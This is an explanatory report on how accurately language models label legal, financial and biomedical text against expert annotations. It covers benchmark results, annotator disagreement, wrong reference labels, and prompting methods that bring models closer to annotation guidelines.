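- procedural history: what earlier courts did
- issue: the question the court has to answer
- rule: the law that applies
- analysis: the court's application of the law to the facts
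- conclusion: the court's answer to a question
- decree: the order that ends the case

The models that Tseng and colleagues tested scored between 37% and 47%, while random guessing would score about 14%. A paragraph in a court decision often serves more than one function, as in this invented example: "An employer must pay for harm its drivers cause while working. Ruiz was delivering parcels when he hit the cyclist. The employer is therefore liable." The paragraph contains a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and the three sentences together are an analysis. The annotator has to judge which function matters most, because the definitions don't determine it.

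The much better scores on federal tax opinions in *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* support this explanation. Its annotators marked passages of any length instead of labeling whole paragraphs. Each passage was meant to express one unit of reasoning, so the text the models received had already been cut to fit one label. The table shows GPT-5.4's F1 on 718 of these passages, with and without the rest of the opinion.

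| Label | With the whole opinion | Passage only |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural history | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Background facts | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Rule | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Analysis | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Conclusion | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Legal rules are worded similarly across opinions, and procedural history has its own vocabulary of appeals and refund claims. Even a simple program that only weighs words and word pairs scored 0.82 on procedural history. Background facts are harder to identify from wording, because in this project a fact counts as background only if it plays no direct part in the court's reasoning. The same sentence about who owned the shares could be background in one opinion and a step of the argument in another, and a model needs the text that follows to label it correctly.

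Conclusions are hard for a similar reason. Courts settle smaller points on the way to the main one. In the tax project, those intermediate answers count as analysis, and only the end of a line of argument counts as a conclusion. When the researchers merged the two labels, GPT-5.4's macro F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.84, though some of that rise would come from having one fewer label, whichever two were merged.

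The paper's classifiers mainly confused rule with analysis. A second project also had the most trouble applying those two labels consistently. *LAMUS* (Wang, Pobbathi and Chen, 2026) labels single sentences from Texas criminal cases as fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or other. Its labelling rules differ from the tax project's in ways that would mislead anyone who knew only the ordinary meaning of the words. The sentences below are invented.

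| Sentence | Tax opinions | LAMUS |
|---|---|---|
| "The officers' search violated the warrant requirement in section 12." | analysis | rule |
| "The search was unlawful, so we turn to the confession." | analysis | conclusion |
| "The defendant appealed in May." | procedural history | fact |

In LAMUS, a sentence that mentions a law and then applies it to the case counts as a rule. The guideline's own table of examples contradicts this convention. It labels as analysis a sentence that refers to a rule and applies it to the case, stating that penalties for the lawyers would have been appropriate if the new Rules of Appellate Procedure had been in force. The prompts for the models omit the convention and define analysis as applying law to fact, so a model that followed them would mislabel the first sentence in the table.

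Wang and colleagues tested mostly small open models. LLaMA-3-8B had the best result without training, scoring 65.4% when it answered from the definitions alone and 75.9% when the prompt asked for short reasons tied to the wording of the sentence. SaulLM-54B, a larger model trained on legal text, rose from 67.4% to 72.8%. Three other models did worse when they gave reasons, including law-LLM, which fell from 60.1% to 28.8%. Written reasoning had strong effects in both directions here, whereas it slightly hurt the large models on the legal datasets in 2025.

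LLaMA-3-8B is a far weaker model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored only 46.5% on the FoDS paragraphs. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the texts and labels differ, but a sentence has much less room than a paragraph for several functions at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash's LAMUS score is unreliable. It was 5.41% with all three kinds of prompt, well below the 17% expected from blind guessing, which points to a fault in reading the model's replies. Wang and colleagues also partly blame parsing.

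The LAMUS paper reports that about 19% of the original human labels were wrong, but that figure may be a mistake. GPT-4 checked 4,042 labelled sentences and flagged 1,058 as doubtful. According to the paper, human reviewers found that 273 of the flagged labels were wrong and the rest were right, and errors from further spot checks brought the estimated total to 785. But 785 is also exactly the number of flagged labels that the reviewers reportedly approved (1,058 minus 273), so the paper may have swapped the two counts. The known error rate is about 7% if the reviewers found 273 errors, and 19% if they found 785.

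LAMUS also includes 2.9 million sentences from the US Supreme Court, but a language model labelled them, so even a perfect match with those labels would show only agreement with that model.

### Why the top of LegalBench is flat

On October 13, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's LegalBench ranking with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, scored 87.03%. The best score rose only about 1.5 points in nearly a year, although models improved a great deal at other work. Earlier progress was much faster, from 64.4% for GPT-3.5 to 80.5% for GPT-4 Turbo.

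The top twenty models on LegalBench are now within three points of one another, and newer ones don't reliably do better. GPT-5.2 scores 82.8%, below the older GPT-5 at 86.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 87.0% and costs $0.75 per million input tokens, while the leader costs $10, so paying more gains very little on the kind of labelling LegalBench covers.

Top scores may level off because the remaining questions are too hard for any current model, or because the reference answers are wrong or arguable. Vals AI's sample question suggests that at least some are arguable. It asks where the US rules for civil lawsuits describe notice requirements. The reference answer is Rule 4, which covers telling people that they are being sued. One model named Rule 5, which covers serving later documents, and mentioned Rule 4 for the summons and complaint. Vals AI marked it wrong but conceded that the question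 is tricky, because both rules deal with service and the question only implies that it means notice of the lawsuit itself. Comparing the leading models' errors is one way to find out how common such questions are. If models from different companies give the same "wrong" answer to the same questions, the reference answers are worth rechecking.

The average also hides results on the tasks that matter here. The full task list from Hazy Research, the Stanford group that hosts LegalBench, includes 38 tasks from CUAD but only one on the function of court paragraphs. If all 162 tasks counted equally, a model that improved from 47% to 94% on court paragraphs would raise its average by 0.3 points. A flat average therefore can't show whether a model has improved greatly on court decisions or not at all.

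Models' scores still differ on other legal tests. Thomson Reuters ran ten models on the same tests for *Thomson*, the report on its own model. Their scores ranged from 76.8% to 84.3% on LegalBench, from 68.3% to 77.2% on a group of contract-understanding tests, and from 55.5% to 86.9% on a benchmark of longer legal assignments from the legal software company Harvey. The model that scored highest on LegalBench scored lowest on the Harvey assignments. DeepSeek-V4 Pro had the lowest LegalBench score but scored 83.1% on the Harvey assignments.

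## How much of the gap comes from expert disagreement or faulty reference labels?

The claim that models are 32% to 43% behind human experts assumes that experts are perfect. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how far short of perfect a real expert would fall.

Suppose two experts each choose the right label 90% of the time on a yes-or-no task, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Two wrong answers always match when there are only two labels, so the experts agree on 82% of items. If one expert's labels serve as the reference, the other expert scores 82%, and so does an equally accurate model whose mistakes are also independent. Subtracting that score from 100% would make the model appear to trail human experts by 18 percentage points, although it is as accurate as they are. A model that made no mistakes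 would score 90%, because 10% of the reference labels are wrong.

Adjudication reduces the problem. A majority vote of three such experts gives the right label on 97.2% of items, and a fourth expert scores 87.8% against it. One of the original three would score 91%, a small advantage over a newcomer or a model, because that expert's own vote helped decide the label.

With more than two labels, the expected score is

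score = m × r + (1 − m) × (1 − r) / (k − 1),

where m is the model's true accuracy, r is the share of reference labels that are right and k is the number of labels. The formula assumes independent mistakes, spread evenly over the wrong labels. The best score on the Federal Reserve sentences in 2025 was 74%, with three labels. If 10% of the reference labels were wrong, a model with that score would really be right about 81% of the time, so faulty labels would explain about 7 of the 26 missing points. A model that shares the annotators' habits gets credit for their mistakes too, and then its score is too high rather than too low.

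### How far people agree on specialist labels

The table shows the best score any model reached on each dataset in the two studies by Tseng and colleagues, and who settled the reference labels.

| Dataset | Best score (%) | Model | Who settled the reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAD (contract clauses) | 87.0 | o3-mini | law students, then lawyers |
| CODA-19 (research abstracts) | 84.5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | biomedical experts |
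| FOMC (Federal Reserve sentences) | 74.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | two annotators |
| REFinD (company filings) | 73.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | crowdworkers, then finance experts |
| AP-Relation (clinical notes) | 71.2 | Claude 3 Opus | two medical students |
| FoDS (court decisions) | 47.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash with self-refine | legal professionals |

Each score is best compared with the rate at which experts agreed before they settled their differences. Tseng and colleagues chose datasets whose experts had reached a consensus, but did not compare the models' scores with any such rate. Shah and colleagues report the agreement between their two annotators in an appendix to the FOMC paper. A score of 74% would be close to human agreement if those two agreed on 78% of the sentences, but well below it if they agreed on 95%.

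For the 2016 filings in REFinD, Kaur and colleagues collected labels from two crowdworkers per item, and from a third where those two differed. They weighted each worker's vote by a trust score, which gave partial credit for near misses such as "founder of" instead of "employee of". Finance experts adjudicated at the end. Their review corrects the crowd's mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often two experts would independently choose the same label.

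Kunilovskaya and colleagues audited 1,603 papers on language technology and found that researchers often fail to report annotator agreement or how they resolved disagreements, which readers need to know to judge a score. For some datasets, agreement can't be measured at all. Hamad, Thakur and colleagues, for example, had one annotator label all 3,025 items of the financial relation dataset in *FIRE* to minimise noise. This may make the labels more consistent, but if that person misread a rule, the error will recur throughout the dataset.

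Expert agreement on similar tasks varies widely. In *DWIE* (2020), a second expert relabelled 100 news articles from scratch. For relations between named things, the two sets of labels had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.66, which rose to 0.87 after the team analysed and corrected the differences. Kappa rose from 0.77 to 0.87 on whether a relation existed and from 0.81 to 0.97 on which relation it was, so the corrections left more disagreement about whether there was a relation than about which one it was. On company filings, GPT-4 also lost most of its points on whether a relation existed, but its false-alarm rate of 70% is far too high for expert disagreement to explain.

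Annotators agree less on sentiment in company reports. In *Multi-Task Learning for Features Extraction in Financial Annual Reports* (2024), 13 annotators labelled 48 sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and all agreed on only 12%. Unanimity is a strict test with that many people, because 13 annotators who were each independently right 85% of the time would all be right on just 12% of sentences (0.85¹³). But kappa was also low, at 0.36.

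For central-bank text, *Op-Fed* reports a human baseline of 0.89 on transcripts of the Fed's meetings. Its labels differ from the FOMC ones, so the comparison is rough. If people also matched 89% of the FOMC labels, the best model, which falls 26 points short of a perfect score, would trail them by 15 points.

The gap on court decisions is the hardest to explain by expert disagreement. For disagreement alone to account for a best score of 47.5%, two lawyers using the same seven definitions would have to disagree on about half the paragraphs. That is possible, since many paragraphs serve several purposes at once, but the task would then be a poor test of both people and models.

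### Mistakes, ambiguous items and wrong labels

A model's label can differ from the reference because the model made a mistake, the item is ambiguous, or the reference is wrong. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives clear examples of the first two from a task in which annotators sort payment records by type of spending.

In one record, the merchant is "Convenience Retail Store" and the title is "Personal Transfer Receipt". All five annotators chose "Daily Necessities". A group of models made a clear mistake by choosing "Transfer & Red Envelope" because of the word "transfer". For another record, from "Leisure Tea House", the annotators split between two reasonable labels. Three chose "Food & Dining", which covers beverages, and two chose "Culture & Leisure", which covers venues such as bars and card rooms.

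A reference label is wrong if it contradicts the project's own rules. For example, REFinD's experts labelled the company director an employee, but under the published rule someone who only sits on the board is a member. An accuracy score counts the tea house, the shop and the director in the same way.

Ke and colleagues built their benchmark, published in October 2026, to show such differences. It has seven tasks, four on text and three on images, with 1,500 items each. Ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items per task and raised questions, which the team used to revise the guidelines. Five of the ten then labelled each item without seeing the others' labels. The whole exercise cost $4,078, or about eight cents a label.

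On average across the seven tasks, 28% of items had fewer than four of the five annotators in agreement. The table covers the text tasks. The human score is the share of an annotator's labels that at least one of the other four also gave. A model's label counts as right if at least two of the five annotators gave it.

| Task | Fewer than four agreed (%) | People (%) | Model, plain prompt (%) | Best system (%) |
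|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of payment | 13.9 | 94.7 | 79.8 | 92.6 |
| Whether a text raises disease privacy | 19.9 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 93.5 |
| Medical terms | 38.9 | 82.8 | 16.1 | 35.9 |
| Topic of social text | 55.2 | 76.8 | 54.2 | 65.0 |

The plain-prompt model was DeepSeek-V3.1, which is not among the strongest models of 2026. The best system used several copies of it and improved their prompts with 200 labelled items per task. That system nearly matched the people on payments and disease privacy.

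The scoring slightly favours the annotators, because an annotator's own label counts towards the two that make it acceptable. If each of the five annotators picks the more common of two labels 90% of the time, each scores 93.4%, while an equally good sixth person, scored as a model is, gets 90.8%. The best system's shortfalls on payments and disease privacy are smaller than this 2.6-point difference, so they aren't evidence that it was worse than the annotators. The 12-point shortfall on social text is too large to explain this way.

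The disease privacy task also shows that the method can be lenient. The task has only two labels, so both count as correct whenever the annotators split three to two. This happened on 19.9% of items, so a model that guessed at random would score about 60%.

Kappa makes the models look even closer to people. Ke and colleagues calculated it by adding the model to the five human annotators as a sixth, and report that their system comes within two points of the human figure. But ten of the 15 pairs among six annotators are pairs of people, so two-thirds of the calculation stays the same whatever the model does. On the social text, the plain-prompt model scored 23 points below the people, but kappa fell only from 0.45 to 0.42.

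On the medical terms task, the plain-prompt model scored 16.1% by the strict measure, but its F1 was 73%, compared with 82% for people. It evidently found most of the terms but seldom produced a list that fully matched an annotator's.

None of the annotators was a clinician. Their degrees were in subjects such as law, computing, human resources and land management. Ke and colleagues say the two medical tasks need no medical expertise, because the labels depend on explicit patterns in the text. The results therefore provide little evidence about labels such as "direct" and "indirect" in a progress note, which require knowing what varices are.

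Models also match experts less often when the experts disagree with each other. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, asked 15 models 885 questions that panels of leading economists had answered, and compared each model's answer with the economists' most common one. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, gave the most common answer 64.6% of the time. Models did worse on recent questions, but about three-quarters of that drop disappeared once the researchers accounted for the economists' disagreement and uncertainty.

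The economists' answers were opinions, not labels on a text, and the most common answer may have had only 40% of the votes. A typical economist would then have given a different answer more often than not. But some of the shortfall came from the models, which chose "Strongly Agree" 0.1% of the time, compared with 13.1% for economists.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by letting reviewers choose more than one label. In *FinGREAT* (2026), three reviewers read 500 passages from company filings and marked every relationship that each passage supported, or none. Under this rule, the tea house could have both labels. The agreement measure gives partial credit when two reviewers' selections overlap.

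### Dividing up the errors

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task itself. Their method is for labels that form a scale, and it works as follows:

1. Experts agree on reference labels.
2. Two new annotators label a small sample with the same instructions that the model receives.
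3. The researchers sort each error, human or model, by its distance from the reference. An error of one step is a "boundary" error, and a larger one is a "conceptual" error.
4. They use the human error rate to estimate how many of the model's errors come from the difficulty of the task, and attribute the rest to the model.

On the Federal Reserve's scale, labeling a dovish sentence neutral would be a boundary error, and labeling it hawkish would be a conceptual error. The distinction is useful because an analyst tracking the Fed's tone can tolerate many more boundary errors than conceptual ones. It would not work for contract clauses or relations between companies, because those labels have no order.

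For each kind of error, the share that Xu and colleagues attribute to the task is

T = h × m / (h + m),

where h is the human error rate and m is the model's. If people make an error on 10% of items and a model on 30%, the task accounts for 7.5 points and the model for the other 22.5.

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 on four education tasks, such as rating the grammar of sentences by second-language learners. GPT-5 was more accurate on all four. Almost all of the improvement came from a drop in errors attributed to the model. Errors attributed to the task changed by less than one point, and changing the prompt also had little effect on them. Xu and colleagues conclude that better models and prompts can't remove errors caused by ambiguity, and that their method of separating the two kinds of error can predict the best score a model could reach.

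The formula produces much of this result. If the error rate of the model in the example fell from 30% to 20%, the task's part would fall only from 7.5 to 6.7 points, while the model's part would fall from 22.5 to 13.3. The formula would give these figures even if all the errors the better model fixed were on ambiguous items, because it uses only the two error rates, not which items people and the model got wrong. It also attributes half the errors to the model when the model and the people have the same error rate.

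It is still worth asking new annotators to label a sample, as Xu and colleagues did with two graduate students and only 40 items per task. That is too few items to estimate rates precisely, but enough to find out whether people can follow the instructions. A more direct analysis would check whether the model's errors fall on the items where the two students also disagreed with the reference labels.

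### How often the reference label is wrong

The most direct way to count wrong reference labels is to have experts recheck a random sample. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), a benchmark on extracting evidence from financial reports in several languages, did this for labels derived by software. Two financial experts independently reviewed about 10% of the items against the definitions in international accounting standards. Their agreement before discussion (kappa) ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 across four tasks. They corrected 1.3% of the numbers on one task and 2.1% of the facts on another, and the corrections changed the models' scores on the audited items by at most 1.4 points.

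Errors were rare in this audit partly because accounting standards define the terms in detail. Experts have more room to disagree about what counts as "hawkish" in the FOMC sentences or "employee of" in REFinD, so the same audit of those datasets might well find more errors.

Another way to check reference answers is to have new experts do the whole task. For *FinQA* (2021), a set of calculation questions on financial reports, two outside finance professionals were paid $2 a question to answer 200 of them. They matched the reference answers 92.3% and 90.1% of the time and agreed with each other 92.7% of the time. If agreement means that they gave the same answer, then on at least 2.6% of the questions they shared an answer that differed from the reference, which often means the reference is wrong.

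At that price the check cost about $800. The professionals hired for *FinQA* did well enough to give a useful upper limit, although Tseng and colleagues thought newcomers would make an unfair comparison. Crowdworkers scored about 51% on the same kind of question. A similar check on Tseng and colleagues' 1,000 items would cost about $4,000 at the same rate, though answering a calculation question differs from choosing a label.

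An approach that takes less work is to recheck only the labels that differ from a model's. In the project on Texas criminal cases, at least about a quarter of the labels that GPT-4 flagged were wrong. That would justify the effort, but it isn't an error rate for the whole dataset, because the project rechecked only the flagged labels.

Rechecking only the labels that the model disputed also biases its score upward. Correcting these labels can raise the score but never lower it, and where the model and the experts gave the same wrong label, the model's answer still counts as correct. To measure accuracy fairly, reviewers also need to check a random sample of the undisputed labels.

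The *FinGREAT* paper notes about its own statistics that agreement between reviewers doesn't prove a label is right. Reviewers can agree perfectly because they all misread a rule in the same way.

### When a reasonable answer still breaks a rule

Expert disagreement explains some of the gap, but it is easy to overstate how much, because a label that is reasonable in general can still be wrong for a particular project.

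The labelling guideline for Brazil's central bank treats a bare announcement of an interest-rate rise as neutral, though few economists would object to calling it "hawkish". If a model labels these announcements hawkish, the count of hawkish sentences will jump after every rise, even when the committee gives no hint about its next move. Similarly, under REFinD's rule, one company's purchase of 60% of another counts as an acquisition. If a model labels it "has shares of", which is also true, a list of acquisitions built from the model's labels will leave it out.

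Reviewers of disputed labels are likely to miss this if they only ask whether the model's answer seems reasonable. They need to compare the answer with the guideline, and if the guideline doesn't cover the case, somebody has to decide what the rule should be. The tea house is ambiguous only because no rule mentions tea houses. If the team added a rule putting them under "Food & Dining", two of the five labels would become mistakes, and so would any model answer that matched those two.

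Ke and colleagues argue that unclear guidelines weren't the main cause of disagreement in their benchmark, because all five annotators gave different labels on only about 1% of items. But a missing rule usually splits people between two readings rather than five, so a longer guideline would probably remove some of the disagreement.

Expert disagreement can justify a model's label only if at least one expert chose that label. If three annotators choose "Food & Dining" and two choose "Culture & Leisure", a model that answers "Transfer & Red Envelope" is still wrong.

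A model that scores as well as a second expert may still make more damaging mistakes. An expert who mislabels a sentence through tiredness will probably get the next similar one right, but a model that takes a rising dollar as a sign of tight policy may do so in every speech it labels, and adding more text will not average out the error.

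## Why do models depart from the written guideline, and what brings them closer?

A model that reads a rising dollar as a sign of tight policy may not have been given the rule, but models also break rules that are in the prompt. The main explanation is that they have already learned meanings for words such as "hawkish", "employee" and "protest" from their training text. Where the project's definition differs from the learned meaning, the model often uses the one it learned.

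### The meaning a label already has

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested this explanation on labels for abusive language. They used nine models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, and six sets of online comments with conflicting definitions of "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive". Their summary for general readers, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example "you are awful at this", which might be toxic in an online game but is not hate speech if it doesn't target a protected group.

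The researchers asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and measured how close the explanation came to the dataset's definition. Models with closer explanations tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one) after adjusting for some datasets being harder than others. The calculation does not adjust for differences between models, so the correlation could arise because some models are better at everything, including writing definitions. The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the comments, and found no sign that memorising raised accuracy.

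Casanova and colleagues first asked for labels without a definition, then added definitions or worked examples. These additions corrected only 34.8% of the wrong answers. The rate was lowest, at 20.8%, for errors that a model had made with more than 90% confidence.

Prompting helped even less than the 34.8% correction rate suggests. The models were wrong on about 20% of comments at first, so correcting 34.8% of those errors should have raised their accuracy by nearly seven points. But the most helpful kind of prompt, which supplied the dataset's own definition, raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. The prompts must therefore also have changed about 5% of the labels from right to wrong.

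Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty reference labels, which a better definition shouldn't lead a model to match. Casanova and colleagues repeated the test on comments that other researchers had collected to reduce a known bias against certain groups. Prompts still corrected fewer than half of each model's errors, so that bias doesn't fully explain the remaining errors.

The definitions did change the models' labels. When the researchers supplied a definition from a different dataset, the models labeled 7 to 12 percentage points fewer comments as abusive if the definition was narrow, and 9 to 13 points more if it was broad. The order in which the models ranked the comments hardly changed. The chance that a model ranked a random abusive comment above a random harmless one was 0.868 with no definition, 0.864 with the right one and 0.849 on average with wrong ones. A definition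 seems to change how readily a model uses a label much more than which texts the model considers the clearest cases.

Average confidence was between 85% and 91% whichever definition the prompt contained, so a project that sends only low-confidence labels to an expert would miss errors caused by a wrong definition.

Abusive language is an everyday subject, and training data probably contains far more discussion of toxicity than of accounting tags. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, found that models often relied on their own understanding of labels in general tasks, while definitions helped more in specialist ones. That fits the large gains from definitions on the accounting tags in company filings. It also suggests that definitions help more with unfamiliar specialist labels than with labels such as "rule", "analysis" or "direct", which are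 ordinary words with a special meaning in the project.

Using a larger model doesn't reliably bring labels closer to the guideline. *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge* (2024), a study of emotion labels, found that larger models stuck more closely to their initial interpretation of a label. Casanova and colleagues found no consistent pattern with size. In the experiment that shuffled definitions among the labels, Mishra and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B, about ten times the size of Mistral-7B, on 200 texts from each of three collections. It followed the new definitions 24.5% of the time on protest reports and on reports of violence in Pakistan, somewhat more than Mistral did. It never followed them on sentences from party manifestos, which had 49 possible labels.

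### Plausible labels that break a rule

The same problem is easier to see in biomedical text, where one can point to the rule that the model broke. Zhao and Goto (2025), in *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?*, first repeated earlier tests of GPT-4 on research abstracts. The prompt contained a short description of the task and three random examples, without the annotation guideline. Zhao and Goto then read through the model's mistakes. Many of the answers were sensible but broke a rule:

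| Text | GPT-4's answer | The project's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mexiletine, a heart drug, "controlled the ventricular tachycardia" | positive correlation | a drug that treats a disease has a "negative correlation" with it |
| "Parkinson's disease (PD)" | one disease mention | the name and the abbreviation are separate mentions |
| healthy people with "apparent deficiency of this enzyme" | "deficiency" is a disease | the word "deficiency" alone never counts |
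| "pineal and retinal tumours" | no label | families of diseases count as well as specific diseases |

The drug example shows how knowledge can mislead. Mexiletine helps patients with a dangerously fast heartbeat, so a reader who takes "positive" to mean "beneficial" will choose the wrong label. The project uses "positive" in its statistical sense, and since more of the drug goes with less of the disease, the correlation is negative.

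GPT-4 also misread some sentences, and no guideline would have prevented those errors. In one case it answered correctly in ordinary prose when the prompt was simple, but incorrectly when the prompt required a detailed output format. It almost never made the formatting errors that had caused trouble for weaker models.

GPT-4 never received the guideline in this test, so its errors can't be counted as failures to follow it. They do show how much a short task description leaves the annotator to decide, and how often a well-informed guess differs from the experts' decision.

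GPT-4 also guessed too many links in BC5CDR, a dataset that records which chemicals in an abstract are linked to which diseases. The experts found an average of 2.16 links per abstract in the test set, and GPT-4 reported 2.88. Even if GPT-4 found every link the experts did, its overall precision could be at most 75%. The extra links may be real, and the experts may have left them out because the project didn't count them.

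BioBERT, a much smaller model that Zhao and Goto trained on the dataset's own labels, reported 2.27 links, close to the experts' rate. Training on hundreds of labelled abstracts let it learn roughly how many links the experts usually mark, which the prompt never gave GPT-4. BioBERT still had a lower F1, at 0.44 against 0.69 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also tended to mark fewer words than the experts when labelling disease names.

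### Three repairs

Zhao and Goto then switched to GPT-4o and tried to supply what the short prompt had lacked.

The researchers first replaced the three random examples they had been giving the model with the three labelled abstracts most similar to the one it had to label. To find them, they converted every abstract into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and picked the closest matches. An abstract about a heart drug would then come with three abstracts on similar subjects, each with the experts' labels.

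Next, they had the model reason through the abstract in ordinary prose, then used a further step to put its conclusions into the required format. They left out the labelled examples here, because they would have had to write out the reasoning for every example in the training set.

Finally, they added the guideline. Pasting in the whole document made almost no difference, and Zhao and Goto suspect that its length made the relevant rules hard for the model to use. The guideline for BioRED, a dataset of relations between things such as genes, drugs and diseases, has 16 pages, about ten of them on relations. They cut those pages into passages according to the kind of pair, such as a disease and a chemical, and had the model work as follows:

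1. Decide which pairs are related, using only the rules on what counts as a related pair for those two kinds of thing.
2. Choose the type of relation, using only the rules on types for the same kinds.
3. Check the answers against the rules for special cases.

The method was simpler for the other datasets. The rules for links between chemicals and diseases take up less than half a page, so the prompt included all of them. The model first marked disease names using a short summary that the researchers had written, and the full guideline was then useful for checking its answers.

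The table shows the F1 scores. The bottom row gives the best result that Zhao and Goto list for a small model trained on each dataset's labels.

| Prompt for GPT-4o | BioRED relations | BC5CDR links | BC5CDR diseases | NCBI diseases | LitCovid topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 0.274 | 0.618 | 0.519 | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Similar examples | 0.318 | 0.654 | 0.634 | 0.695 | 0.798 |
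| Similar examples and guideline | 0.497 | 0.647 | 0.659 | 0.767 | – |
| Reasoning first | 0.406 | 0.741 | 0.684 | 0.757 | 0.873 |
| Reasoning first and guideline | 0.567 | 0.781 | 0.760 | 0.810 | – |
| Small trained model | 0.589 | 0.650 | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.861 |

(A later table in the paper gives 0.871 for the chemical and disease links instead of 0.781. That must be a slip, because an F1 can't be higher than the average of precision and recall, here 0.761 and 0.833.)

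The guideline helped most on BioRED, which has the most complicated rules. It raised the score by 18 points for the prompt with similar examples and by 16 points for the one with reasoning. With the guideline, GPT-4o scored about two points below the small trained model, a gap that could be due to chance, as the test set has about 1,160 relations. GPT-4o still found fewer of the relations than the trained model (53% against 60%), but a larger share of those it reported were correct (61% against 57%).

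Even after the repairs, GPT-4o scored about nine points below the trained model on one disease-name dataset and eleven points below on the other. It beat the trained models at identifying links between chemicals and diseases and at labeling the topics of coronavirus papers. The comparison for the links is weak, though, because Zhao and Goto couldn't find a published result for a model of BioBERT's type. They trained their own, which worked only after they removed many of the unrelated pairs from its training data.

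They also had a program rewrite the prompt whenever the model's label frequencies differed from the experts'. This added only about two points on each of the two datasets they tried and took a lot of computing. Some of the new prompts just repeated the frequency statistics, which don't help a model label a single abstract.

### Why reasoning helped here

Chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering, raised F1 by 8 to 17 points over the short instructions on the five datasets in the table, but made almost no difference in the tests by Tseng and colleagues. In those tests the model chose a one-word label for one short passage, so it had little to work out.

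Marking relations takes many decisions. An abstract that mentions three drugs and four diseases contains twelve possible pairs, and the model has to decide which are related. If it has to list them straight away, it makes those decisions while writing the answer. Zhao and Goto think the strict output format cuts off reasoning the model would otherwise have written, and the case in which a simpler prompt gave the right answer supports this. Diagnosis coding, where chain of thought also helped, is another task with a lot to work out.

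Reasoning also depends on the guidance in the prompt. In BioRED, the model could reason its way to the rule on drug treatments only once the prompt contained it. Reasoning can't settle whether a court paragraph is mainly a rule or mainly an analysis if the guideline has no test for "mainly".

Zhao and Goto gave the same guideline passages to OpenAI's o1-mini, which has built-in reasoning. It reached 0.456 on BioRED and 0.703 on the chemical and disease links, well below GPT-4o with separate reasoning and formatting. They attributed this to o1-mini's size. But more recently, in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) found that reasoning models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families did better than ordinary ones at marking diseases, chemicals and other terms under a guideline.

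### What similar examples contribute

Mishra and colleagues found that similar labelled examples help mostly by showing the model which labels similar texts received, rather than by teaching it the guideline. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, adding the 20 most similar labelled reports to the prompt raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.548 to 0.774. Giving each report the most common label among the same 20 neighbours, without a language model, recovered 93% of that gain. The same method recovered 75% of the gain on party manifestos.

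Similar texts tend to have the same label, so the neighbours' labels are strong evidence even if the model doesn't apply the definition. Random examples lowered the scores. The language model contributed most when the neighbours' labels differed.

When Mishra and colleagues shuffled the definitions but kept the old labels on the examples, Mistral almost never followed the new scheme (F1 of about 0.02). When they relabelled the examples to match the new definitions, its F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. So a team that redefines "protest" but leaves old labelled reports in the prompt will mostly get labels that follow the old definition.

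In *A Guideline-Augmented Multi-Agent Framework for Schema-as-Code Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues turn the examples into rules instead. A program drafts rules from labelled texts, checks them against the labelled data, and uses the reliable ones as a guideline for marking biomedical terms. Across two models and three datasets, this gave the best result in four of the six combinations. It could suit a project that has kept its labels but has lost its guideline or never wrote down its annotators' conventions.

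### Rewriting the guideline for a model

Legal researchers were editing guidelines for GPT-4 soon after its release. *Can GPT-4 Support Analysis of Textual Data* (Savelka, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) used 256 sentences from court decisions, each containing a phrase from a law, such as "digital musical recording". GPT-4 rated how useful each sentence was for explaining the phrase, as high, certain, potential or no value. It received nearly the same multi-page guideline as the law students who had already labelled the sentences.

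The researchers compared GPT-4 and the students with the final labels, using a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. GPT-4 scored 0.51, about the same as the stronger group of students, who scored above 0.5. The weaker group scored below 0.4. Two legal scholars had agreed with each other at 0.79. GPT-4's accuracy was only 46%, while always answering "potential value" would have been right 62.5% of the time, because 160 of the 256 sentences had that label.

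GPT-4 used the label "certain value" far too often. Under the guideline, the label applied if a sentence allowed even "modest or quite vague" conclusions about the phrase, and almost any sentence does. The researchers narrowed the definition to sentences that explain the phrase implicitly. F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.57 and accuracy from 46% to 55%, although GPT-4 now used the label too rarely. They tested the new wording on the same sentences where they had found the problem, so the gain on new sentences could be smaller.

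With the old wording, asking for an explanation before the label lowered accuracy from 46% to 40%, and GPT-4 overused "certain value" even more. With the new wording, the same request raised accuracy from 55% to 57%. Asking for an explanation first can therefore produce more wrong labels when the rule is too broad.

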